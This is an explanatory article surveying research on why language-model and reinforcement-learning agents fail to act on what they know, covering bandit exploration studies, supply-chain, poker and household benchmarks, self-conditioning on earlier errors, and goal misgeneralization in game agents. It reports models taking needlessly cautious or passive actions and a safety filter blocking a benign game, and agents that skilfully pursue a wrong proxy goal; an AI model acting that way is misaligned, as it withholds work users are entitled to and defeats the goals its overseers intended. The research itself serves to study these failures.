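The model is unlikely to have misread its instructions. Schmied and colleagues got similar results with several stronger prompts, including one that told the model that buttons with infinite values were strictly better and that it should always prefer them.

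### What the greedy label means

"Greedy" usually describes an agent that takes the highest immediate reward. This experiment uses the word differently, as an example with five buttons shows. The agent has pressed A six times, with an average reward of 0.5, and B twice, with an average of 0.3. It has not tried C, D or E.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
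| A | 6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| B | 2 | 0.3 | 1.44 | 1.74 |
| C, D, E | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

An agent following UCB would press C, D or E, and the researchers would label this optimal. They would label B greedy, because it has the highest UCB value of the two buttons already tried. An agent that wanted only immediate reward would press A if it expected less than 0.5 from an untried button, and the researchers would label that choice "other".

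The label therefore doesn't show that the model was pursuing immediate reward. In many histories, the button with the best average also has the highest UCB value among those tried, so the two meanings pick out the same button. The published results don't show how often they differed.

Once the model has tried every button, the tried button with the highest UCB value is the optimal choice, so greedy and optimal actions can differ only while at least one button is untried. In every greedy action (65% of the total), the model therefore passed over a button it had never pressed. If the model had tried every button and then chosen the one with the highest average instead of the highest UCB value, the researchers would have recorded the action as "other".

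The scoring also makes "knowing" easier than it sounds. While a button is untried, the model can count as "knowing" by identifying that button and giving it an infinite value, even if every other value is wrong.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* includes one transcript in which this happens. The model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It gave the untried buttons infinite values and noted that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest value, and pressed green. It had also miscalculated green's average as 0.92 instead of 0.79.

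The model falsely concluded that green had the highest value, then acted on that conclusion. The researchers present this as a case of knowing without doing, but the model made its error when it compared the values, before it acted. It still failed to use information it had just written down, but a harness that read the values and pressed the highest-scoring button would have avoided the error. The transcript is only an illustration, and the researchers don't report how many of the greedy actions followed a similar false conclusion.

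### Coverage and frequency bias by model size

The researchers also tested how much Gemma 2 explored when they asked it to maximise reward without telling it to calculate UCB values. They measured action coverage, the share of buttons the model tried at least once. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the 2B model (about 2 billion parameters) tried 40% of the buttons, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without chain of thought, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried 45%.

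The models did most of their exploring in the first ten or so presses. When the researchers extended the game to 100 presses for the 2B and 27B models, coverage stayed flat. The promise to explore "later" in the transcript was probably typical in this respect. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, including one with 70 billion parameters, also stopped exploring early.

The smallest model had a different problem, which the researchers call frequency bias. They built short histories of random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and measured which button the model was likely to choose next. The 2B model favoured the most frequent button 96% of the time, even though another button had given a better reward. The 27B model did so 14% of the time and mostly chose the button with the best reward so far.

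Frequency bias looks more like a habit than an objective. The researchers suggest it may come from pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text, or from a lack of capability. The wording of the task may also have contributed. Each prompt ended by asking the model what it predicted next, which a weak model could interpret as a request to continue the pattern, though the 27B model was given the same wording and largely avoided the mistake.

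### Execution failure or short-sighted objective

Schmied and colleagues treat the gap as a failure to act on knowledge. On this view, the model is trying to maximise its total reward and has worked out that it should press an untried button, but doesn't press it.

The same behaviour could also come from a short-sighted objective, such as maximising only the reward from the next press. A model with this objective could still calculate UCB values when asked, but it would have no reason to use them, so it would press a button that has already given high rewards. This would be a goal mismatch, because the researchers asked for the highest total over all the presses. As the planner-reward result implies, the choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

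The researchers tried several ways of improving the models' choices, mostly in games with ten buttons. Each explanation makes predictions about these interventions, although the researchers did not design the interventions to separate the two explanations.

| Intervention | Result | Prediction if execution fails | Prediction if the objective is short-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model try every button first | Much lower regret at every model size | Better choices, if the fault only affects untried buttons | Better choices, because the best next press is now usually good for the total too |
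| Reinforcement learning on the game's rewards | Lower regret, and coverage up 12 points for the 2B model | Better choices | Better choices, because training can change the objective |
| Add a reward of 1 for each new button during training | Coverage up from 50% to 70% | More exploration | More exploration, until no button is untried |
| Allow more reasoning tokens during training | Lower regret | Better choices | Little change in exploration |
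| Train the model to imitate UCB | Regret close to UCB's | Better choices | Better choices, because imitation replaces the old behaviour |

The first version of *LLMs are Greedy Agents* reported that the 27B model almost closed the gap to UCB when every button was tried first. This rules out one kind of execution failure, because a model that could never turn its estimates into sensible choices would have kept choosing badly. The remaining explanations are that the model has a specific difficulty with untried buttons or that it prefers buttons with known rewards.

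The success of reinforcement learning is weak evidence about the cause, because the training would correct a short-sighted objective as well as an execution failure. It credited each press with the rewards that came after it in the same game, so the models learned to value later rewards. Lower regret also doesn't always mean better exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained 7B models on bandits and found that their regret fell, but they permanently abandoned the best button more often than the untrained model did. Models trained to imitate UCB outperformed it by exploiting more.

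The exploration bonus comes closer to a real test of the short-sighted explanation. The buttons' averages all lay between 0 and 1, so an extra reward of 1 for trying a new button made any new button at least as good, on average, as any old one. A short-sighted agent that had fully learned this reward would have tried all ten buttons, but the 2B model tried only 70% of them. This counts slightly against the explanation, although the model may have needed more training.

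Experiments with reasoning provide better evidence. Asking a model to think before it acts, without further training, doesn't change what it has learned to value, yet this raised Gemma 2's coverage from about 25% to between 40% and 65%. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found a similar effect in OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With more thinking, these models generally did more directed exploration, which means choosing an option because it is uncertain, and less random exploration. If a model's objective covered only the next reward, thinking for longer would not lead it to explore more. But reasoning is not a complete remedy, since Gemma 2 27B had 2,048 tokens per step in the knowing-doing test and still passed over untried buttons.

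When Schmied and colleagues named the buttons with numbers instead of colours, the 27B model's coverage of ten buttons rose from 65% to almost 90%. The rewards and the request were the same, so a fixed short-sighted objective doesn't easily explain the difference. A fault in how the model handles the task's text seems more likely.

Training on UCB's choices shows that the network can learn a good exploration policy. The researchers used 32,000 example games, some with written calculations and some with only the chosen buttons, and both kinds brought the model close to UCB. With the second kind, the model learned to explore well without writing down any UCB values. But this training would probably have worked whatever caused the original behaviour.

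Exploring less than UCB can be sensible. With 20 buttons, UCB uses its first 20 presses to try each button once, which leaves only 30 presses to benefit from what it has learned. The 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB after 50 presses in this setting. The researchers call this an artefact of the short game, but the models had been asked to play a short game. Failing to match UCB is therefore weak evidence of a fault when a model has been told only to maximise its total reward. In the knowing-doing test, the model was told to follow UCB, so its departures were errors whatever their effect on the total.

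Later work has sometimes assumed that the gap is an execution failure. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied small agents that search scientific papers for answers. An agent might correctly work out that the answer was in another section and then repeat the same search. The researchers trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to draft a plan and then follow it, which made them more efficient without reducing their accuracy. This is useful for building better agents, but the training rewards successful answers, so it could have worked by correcting a wrong objective rather than by fixing execution.

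### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary the number of presses the agent has left. If the agent's goal is only to get the most from its next press, that number should not affect its choice. An agent trying to get the highest total reward should explore less when only one press remains, even if it often fails to carry out its plans.

Psychologists already have a suitable method, the horizon task. Participants choose between two options. They first make some instructed choices, which control what they know about each option, and then make either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six choices left. In data from 1,392 participants, *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) confirmed that the number of choices left affects exploration. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) has run the task on language models, but to test how well they imitate people.

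To study the knowing-doing gap, researchers would also need to ask the model which option is best for the total reward given the number of presses left. UCB could not supply the correct answer because its formula ignores that number, but with two options and only a few presses, researchers could calculate the best choice directly.

If the model explored more when it had more choices left, that would be strong evidence against the short-sighted explanation. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because a habit of repeating familiar buttons would also be unaffected by the number of choices left. To help distinguish the two explanations, the researchers could offer an immediate reward for pressing a new button, stated in the prompt and without any training. A short-sighted agent should then try new buttons, while an agent with a fixed habit should keep pressing familiar ones.

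The 100-press games in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* are only a partial substitute. The models didn't resume exploring when they had more time, but there was no comparison game in which exploring was worthless.

### Results from newer models

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and all the models in the study were small or medium-sized. Schmied and colleagues expected their findings to hold for larger models but did not test this. Experiments from 2026 show that newer models still often explore badly, though not always for the reason the Gemma results suggest.

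*Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple programs which explored first and exploited later beat language models on every task and with every budget it tested. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds in which to delegate work to one of two other agents. They often settled on one within the first few rounds and never reconsidered, even when the other was better. Making a model's output more random is unlikely to help, because *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that this changed how the behaviour looked but not the underlying strategy.

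Some recent models do well on an easy bandit. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on games with three options. When the options had meaningless names and the rewards had no noise, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B had regret of 0.15 to 0.16, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, compared with 0.15 for UCB. An agent that picked an option at random and stayed with it would average 0.5, so these models must have explored. But when the worst option was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90.

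Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when the average rewards were −25, −50 and −75 than when they were 75, 50 and 25. The differences between options were the same in both cases, so the value of exploring was too. A short-sighted agent that expected an unknown option to give a reward of about zero would behave this way, staying with an option that gave a positive reward and leaving one that gave a negative reward. The researchers' explanation is that models have learned from their training text what rewards usually look like. The two explanations are compatible, because a short-sighted agent's expectations could come from that text.

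Models also seem to gather information poorly when they have no immediate reward to chase. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time while the others showed red half the time. The agent had between 2 and 15 presses to gather evidence before naming the unusual button. The presses earned nothing, and only the final answer counted. Longer reasoning cut the losses from bad final answers by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from badly chosen presses by only 3.0. Every model chose its presses less well than the human participants did. The best strategy in this task is to keep pressing the likeliest button, so the experiment doesn't measure exploration in the usual sense. Still, it shows that a short-sighted desire for reward can't explain all of the models' bad choices.

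The most relevant study of frontier reasoning models uses a harder task than a bandit. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and received the real results from existing datasets. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning texts, yet they mostly chose experiments close to ones already in the prompt. How strongly a model said it intended to explore did not correlate with how new or unusual its choices were. Adding an instruction to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty changed none of the measures of exploration.

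Akke and colleagues conclude that the models intend to explore but can't tell which experiments would be informative. Their best evidence comes from a version in which the models had a statistical tool. When the researchers removed the past results from the prompt, so that the models could learn from them only through the tool, the models' choices became much more exploratory. A model that preferred immediate results could still have chosen the tool's purely greedy setting. But the researchers had also stopped the models from filtering the tool's suggestions by hand, so some of the extra exploration may have come from the tool.

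If this interpretation is right, the newer models' problem differs from the one in the Gemma transcript. Gemma 2 had assigned infinite values to the untried buttons and could have pressed any of them. The models choosing experiments seem not to have identified the uncertain options, so they lacked the knowledge that would make their problem an execution failure.

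## Longer tasks that separate not knowing from not acting

An agent playing a bandit can see everything relevant in a list of past presses. In a longer task, it also has to work out what is happening around it, so it may fail because it misunderstood its situation or because it understood the situation but responded badly.

*BALROG* suggested in 2024 that language models sometimes fail to act on what they know, since they died in NetHack from dangers they could describe. It scored models from 0 to 100 on six game environments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the text versions, with an average of 32.6, and no model averaged more than 1.6 in NetHack. These scores are now out of date, and the benchmark's team keeps a leaderboard for newer models. But newer systems can still struggle with unfamiliar games. Epoch AI, a research group, gave AI systems the rulebook, card database and map for Earthborne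 Rangers, a card-based adventure game that can take people dozens of attempts to master. The systems played it 10 or 30 times without getting better.

A final score can't show why a model did badly. *BALROG* bases its NetHack score on the highest dungeon level and experience level a model reaches, so dying from rotten food affects the score in the same way whether or not the model had recognised the danger. Asking the model about rotten food doesn't show whether it recognised the danger during the game, because it can know that rotten food is dangerous without noticing that the food it is about to eat is rotten. Some low scores were also unrelated to how the models played. Google's Gemini models scored zero in the text game TextWorld because Google's software flagged the game's prompts as unsafe.

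Two models can also fail the same game for different reasons. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares two 2026 models on games whose rules the player has to discover. Claude Opus 4.7 quickly spotted how a game worked but was more likely to commit to a false theory, while GPT-5.5 failed to turn what it saw into a theory.

### A supply task with a fair comparison

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) measures an agent's understanding separately from its response. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden factors affect its costs: customer demand, the health of a supplier, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. The agent sees only weekly symptoms, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Some are misleading, since the supplier's scorecard always looks one level better than the truth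 and the first week of a canal closure looks exactly like a false alarm.

Each week the agent chooses how many units to order, which can be zero, and has to write down its reasons. Sea freight normally costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week. Every unit of demand the agent can't meet costs $20, and every unit in storage or in transit costs $1 a week. An agent that notices a problem early can therefore use the cheaper sea freight to deal with it.

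The agent's actions don't affect the hidden factors. A random seed fixes all 26 weeks in advance, so different players can face the same problems.

Some earlier benchmarks compared agents with a reference player that could see hidden information. An agent's shortfall then included the cost of not having that information. The reference player in *STOCKTAKE* sees only what the agent sees. Each week, it takes these steps:

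1. It uses the new symptoms to update the probability of each possible state of each hidden factor.
2. It simulates about 200 possible futures from those probabilities.
3. It estimates what each order on a short list would cost across those futures.
4. It places the cheapest order.

Deb and Krishnan also ran a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level every week and ignores the symptoms. The two players give the ends of a scale:

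Skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference player)

A skill of 0 means the agent did no better than the simple rule, and a skill of 1 means it matched the reference player. On one seed, the total cost was $9,101 for the simple rule, $6,932 for the reference player and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5, so Sonnet's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

Two other measures come from the agent's written reasons. A separate language model reads these reasons and records which factors the agent describes as current problems. The detection lag is the number of weeks between the start of a problem and the agent's first mention of it. The knowing-doing rate is the share of weeks in which the agent correctly named a problem but still ran out of stock. This differs from the knowing-doing gap defined earlier, because an agent can name a problem without identifying the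 right order to place.

Four models each played 50 seeds once.

| Model | Average skill | Problems detected | Average detection lag (weeks) | Knowing-doing rate | Seeds on which it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 88% | 0.40 | 26% | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 88% | 0.42 | 34% | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | 87% | 0.32 | 24% | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 84% | 0.32 | 26% | 28 |

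The models detected problems about equally well, but their costs differed greatly. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected problems fastest, yet on about half the seeds they did worse than a rule with no problem detection.

The knowing-doing rate is harder to interpret. Grok 4.5 had the lowest rate and a negative skill, probably because it avoided shortages by paying too much for protection. All four models also ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had correctly named a problem than in weeks when they had missed one (34% versus 19% for Claude Sonnet 5), probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand. An empty shelf may also result from an order placed weeks earlier.

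The written reasons show more clearly what went wrong. On one seed, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified congestion at the port. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit, even though those units were stuck behind the congestion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake during a two-week canal closure. It locked in freight prices for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units, although it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way.

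Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mostly in control, meaning the choice of action, and not in estimating the hidden factors. But neither example shows an agent working out the right order and then placing a different one. Claude Sonnet 5 treated the trapped stock as available and decided accordingly. The researchers also disclose that the reference player had an advantage, because it knew exactly how likely each problem was to start and to continue, while the models had only a description in words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have bought so much protection because it expected a longer closure, which would be a mistaken belief about the future. Giving the models the same probabilities would help test this.

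### Asking about the facts and the action separately

*STOCKTAKE* can detect what an agent knows only if the agent writes it down. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) used direct questions instead. It compared 17 fast systems, which choose from a list of options without writing any reasoning, with GPT-6.1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The test used 19,663 situations from household simulations, text games, customer service and other tasks. In each one, a system chose the next action and separately answered factual questions about the record so far, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying. The system never saw its answer to one question while answering another.

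For the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. GPT-6.1 had the highest share.

These percentages make reading errors look less important than they are. GPT-6.1 answered every factual question correctly in 94% of situations, so most of its wrong actions would follow a correct reading even if misreading had no effect. It chose wrongly in 10.5% of the situations it read correctly, but in 29.9% of those where it got a fact wrong. When Li and colleagues calculated the best moves exactly, they also found that 34% of GPT-6.1's apparent errors after correct reading in the household simulation ALFWorld, and 96% of those in TextWorld, were equally good moves.

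Another difficulty is that the questions may leave out something the agent needs to know. Suppose an investigator asks the agent at the locked door only whether it has the key and whether the door is locked. The answers are the same whether the key lies to the left or to the right, but the right move is different. Li and colleagues therefore propose a check that doesn't involve the model. They group together all the situations, S, that have the same correct answers. If G(s) is the set of right actions in situation s, the questions are sufficient only if

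⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over every s in S

There must be at least one action that is right in every situation in the group. Otherwise, an agent that answers correctly and then makes a wrong move may lack knowledge that the questions didn't test.

### Several causes of the same gap

Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which the agent has four ordered rules and must apply the first one whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does. In each situation, a record establishes eight facts, four of which matter to the rules. JEV, a commercial system from TypeSafe AI, read the relevant facts almost perfectly, but its choice of action depended heavily on how it received them.

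| What JEV received | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| The record | 79.1% |
| The record and a list of the four relevant facts | 97.4% |
| The record and a list of the four irrelevant facts | 75.1% |
| A list of all eight facts, without the record | 100% |
| The record and JEV's own answers to the factual questions | 96.8% |

JEV could find the facts and apply the rules, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. An ordinary program that applied the rules to JEV's own answers chose correctly 99.6% of the time. This is strong evidence of an execution failure, because JEV had already shown it could extract the information it failed to combine.

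Clef, a model from Cloudflare, instead tended to act on true facts that none of the rules mentioned. Removing those facts from the record raised its accuracy by 33 points, to 92.4%. GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, chose correctly 92.8% of the time. It had misread at least one relevant fact in most of the cases it got wrong, so reading the facts more accurately would help it more than using them better.

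In ALFWorld, the agent has to choose its own next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to the sink. JEV chose the right action there 71.6% of the time. Giving it a list of relevant facts raised that by only 5.3 points, while telling it the next sub-goal raised it by 16.3. When asked to name the next sub-goal, JEV was right about two-thirds of the time.

JEV made 183 errors on these tasks without help. In 41% of them, it had answered every factual question correctly but named the wrong sub-goal, which suggests it didn't know what to do next. In another 37%, it had given the facts and the sub-goal correctly when asked separately, but still chose the wrong action. These errors come closest to an execution failure, although JEV may have worked out the sub-goal only because someone asked for it.

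Extra information can also make choices worse. Sometimes the agent had seen one of the objects it needed but still had to find another. In these cases, a correct list of facts, including the places not yet searched, cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma-4-31B from 65.9% to 34.1%, because the model went searching instead of fetching the object it had already seen. So if restating the facts doesn't help an agent, an investigator can't conclude that its objective is the cause.

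### Giving or withholding the knowledge

Another approach is to control what the agent knows. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 15 professional tasks whose correct answers depend on private conventions. In one, the agent works out the cost of a product from its parts. Under the conventions in a short file, overhead is 12% and compounds at every level of assembly, and a part with no listed price counts as free. Without the file, a capable agent can give a reasonable answer but cannot know which conventions the checker uses.

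Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task five times with the file and five times without it, under identical instructions. It passed 51 of 75 attempts with the file and none without it. On the product-cost task, it passed all five attempts with the correct file but failed all five when the researchers gave it a version with plausible but wrong conventions. Its success therefore depended on the file's contents and not just on having a file.

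Failures without the file are clearly due to ignorance, but the cause of the 24 failures with the file is less clear. Fifteen of them came from three tasks that the model never passed, so it may have lacked the skill to do them.

Qwen3.6-Plus, running in a different harness, passed only 17 of 75 attempts with the file. Tian and colleagues investigated two tasks it had failed every time. They put the file and the data into an ordinary conversation, using a smaller dataset for one task, and asked the model to restate the conventions and then solve the problem. It did both correctly in all 20 conversations.

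The model could therefore understand the conventions and apply them. The researchers think it failed as an agent because it had trouble with some combination of using tools, finding files and formatting its output, but they didn't separate these possibilities. If the model never found the file, it failed because it didn't have the information when it acted. If it read the file and then wrote the answer in the wrong format, it had the information but failed to carry out the task correctly.

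Agents commonly do better on the parts of a task than on the whole. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that doing well on separate sub-tasks doesn't reliably lead to success on the full task.

### Supplying the plan and counting the steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge needed for a task, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, and the plan was a series of those words, given one per turn. On each turn, the model looked up the word's number and added it to a running total.

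Even a small chance of error matters in a long task. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without error. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. A model that seems only slightly better on short tasks may therefore be far better on long ones.

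The formula assumes constant accuracy, but accuracy fell in the experiments. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, yet fewer than half its runs were still free of errors by turn 15. A constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% per turn or lower to produce that result. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline isn't just the effect of carrying an early mistake forward.

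### How earlier errors lead to new ones

A model's accuracy could fall because its context (the text it works from) gets longer, or because that context contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower on turn 100 than on the first turn, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. This effect shrank with model size, and models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But when the history contained errors, accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They explain that language models learn to produce a likely continuation of the preceding text, and after a series of wrong answers,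 another wrong answer is likely.

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training on rewards may have shifted their goal from continuing a pattern toward getting the answer right. The harness also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, which may have helped them treat each turn as new. For models without this training, showing only the most recent turns improved accuracy, while telling them to check their earlier answers gave mixed results.

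Something similar may happen in tasks more realistic than the adding task. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and estimated that the failure resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (a test for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a shopping simulation) and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures depend on judgement, because it is often unclear which steps in such tasks were wrong.

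An agent can also keep making mistakes without having a different objective because of self-conditioning, where earlier mistakes in its context make later ones more likely. Restarting it from the same point with the earlier mistakes corrected would help show whether they caused the later ones.

### Between the reasoning and the conclusion

An agent with the right information might reason its way to the wrong decision, or reach the right decision and then do something else. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used poker to separate these possibilities. Language models played against copies of themselves and had to state a decision before submitting an action.

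When a model wrote its decision on a clearly marked line, it almost always did what it had said. The decision and the action disagreed in 0.3% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and none for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When Wang used a program to extract the decision from phrases in the model's reasoning, the apparent disagreement was between 22% and 33%. Most of this was due to errors by the program, which often picked an option the model had mentioned and rejected.

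To study the earlier step, Wang asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write down its equity, which is its estimated chance of winning, and the pot odds, which are the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call. It then had to apply this rule:

- fold if equity is below the pot odds
- raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds
- otherwise call.

In one hand, the model gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.25. It correctly worked out that it should raise with equity above 0.30, then judged that 0.42 was "not significantly above" this and called. In 65% of the errors Wang could interpret, the model likewise had the rule and reasonable estimates, but its decision didn't follow from them. Only 19% came from a badly wrong equity estimate, and the rest were close to a threshold.

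The Gemma bandit transcript and Claude Sonnet 5's order in *STOCKTAKE* show similar failures, because each choice followed from a false conclusion. In all three cases, making the agent stick to its stated decision would have changed nothing.

The evidence for this pattern is still narrow. The 65% figure comes from one model playing 50 hands. The finding that models do what they say comes from three models, but those models stated each decision immediately before acting on it. An agent that must stick to a decision over many steps has more chances to depart from it, as the adding task shows.

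Wang also reports that putting the rule in the prompt doesn't make models follow it better, but that comparison is flawed because the prompt's rule didn't match the scoring rule. The prompt told models to "call or raise" when equity was above the pot odds, while the scoring required a raise when equity exceeded them by more than 0.05. A model could follow its instructions by calling and still be marked wrong.

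### Taking the objective for granted

Most of these designs set the agent's objective through instructions and assume that the agent has adopted it. The adding task supports this assumption best, because a model that adds correctly for several turns before making a mistake was probably trying to add. In the richer tasks, an agent with a different preference could produce the same result as one that fails to use information.

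In 97% of the cases where Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplied the rule in poker, the rule called for a raise and the model chose something more passive. Wang interprets this as caution overriding a calculation. But the prompt also gave the model the goal of winning chips, and the rule was a simple benchmark that Wang doesn't present as the best way to play. The model may have estimated that a call would win more chips, or it may have preferred to avoid risk.

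GPT-6.1 showed a similar tendency in the customer-service tasks of *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. When the expected next step was to use a tool, usually to make a change the customer had just confirmed, it instead wrote back to the customer in 16.7% of cases and looked something up again in another 5.3%. These choices made up 80% of its errors on those tasks. Li and colleagues attribute them to a preference for caution, but they can't tell from their scoring whether the model preferred caution or failed to act on what it had read.

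The same doubt applies to *STOCKTAKE*. An agent that cared more about avoiding shortages than about total cost would buy too much protection, as Deb and Krishnan say the two weakest models did. One test would be to show the agent the expected total cost of each possible order. If it had been miscalculating, it should then choose the cheapest order. If it still paid extra to avoid shortages, a different objective would become more likely, especially if the penalty for a shortage was very small.

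## Game-playing networks that skilfully pursue the wrong goal

Researchers can deliberately train an agent to pursue the wrong goal. They train it in a game where the intended goal and a simpler goal earn the same reward, then change the game so that the two goals call for different actions. The agents in these experiments are fairly small networks trained by reinforcement learning, and they receive no instructions they could misread. The remaining possible explanations for their mistakes are a goal mismatch, a mistaken belief and an execution failure.

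### Four games with a misleading pattern

Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported the first experiments of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022; early version 2021). They adapted games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. In each game, a pattern held during training but not in the test.

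| Game | Pattern in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun: get past enemies and obstacles to a coin | The coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall | The coin is in a random place | Ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
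| Maze with a yellow line | The target is always both yellow and a line | The maze contains a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests: only opening chests earns reward | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The agents kept their skills. In CoinRun, the agent avoided enemies and obstacles on its way to the end of the level, and the maze agents found their way through unfamiliar mazes. The agent in keys and chests collected keys and opened chests, but it went out of its way to pick up keys it would never need. The 89% figure comes from 102 attempts and excludes those in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

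Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill. It compares two probabilities for the agent's path, τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R and measures how likely the path is for an agent that pursues one of them. The second runs over devices d, fixed rules that react only to their immediate input. The weights η express how plausible each goal or device is before anyone has watched the agent. If the agent earns little reward and the first sum is larger than the second, the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization.

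The researchers tried the method on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent to a path straight to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to a path that wandered at random until it crossed a memorised route. The method can therefore separate purposeful movement from wandering, given its assumptions about devices. But it can't distinguish a wrong goal from a mistaken belief, because an agent that wanted the coin and wrongly believed it was at the end of the level would also head straight there.

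### Value estimates that disagree with actions

Each of these agents has two learned parts. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. During training, the critic's estimates help adjust the actor.

Langosco and colleagues compared the actor and the critic in CoinRun. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage. They then altered the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and went through all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value being next to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

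The critic plays no part in choosing moves after training, so an agent that acts against its own value estimates isn't a clear case of knowing without doing. The disagreement still matters because someone who inferred the agent's objective from those estimates would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

### How often training has to separate the two goals

The CoinRun agents did much better when 2% of their training levels had the coin in a random place. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region at the top right and varied the region's size. As the region grew, the agents found cheese elsewhere in the maze more often, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

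*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that the threshold is not always 2%. The researchers rebuilt the cheese maze and keys and chests as simpler grid games and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. Standard training produced the wrong goal in both games until that share reached about 10%. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, 1% was enough.

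They also explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose scores in every level lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals differ in a share α of the levels. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly gets the best possible score in the other levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, training can stop with this agent. If the goals differ in 1% of levels, ignoring the cheese lowers the average score by at most 0.01.

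Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning the largest gap between the best possible score and its own. For an agent that ignores the cheese, these are levels where the cheese is away from the corner. In the cheese maze, every regret-based method they tried produced agents that pursued the intended goal when 1% of the levels distinguished the two goals. The best method succeeded in all three games even at 0.001%, the smallest nonzero share tested, but it required calculating the best possible score exactly. When the same method estimated that score from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than standard training in keys and chests.

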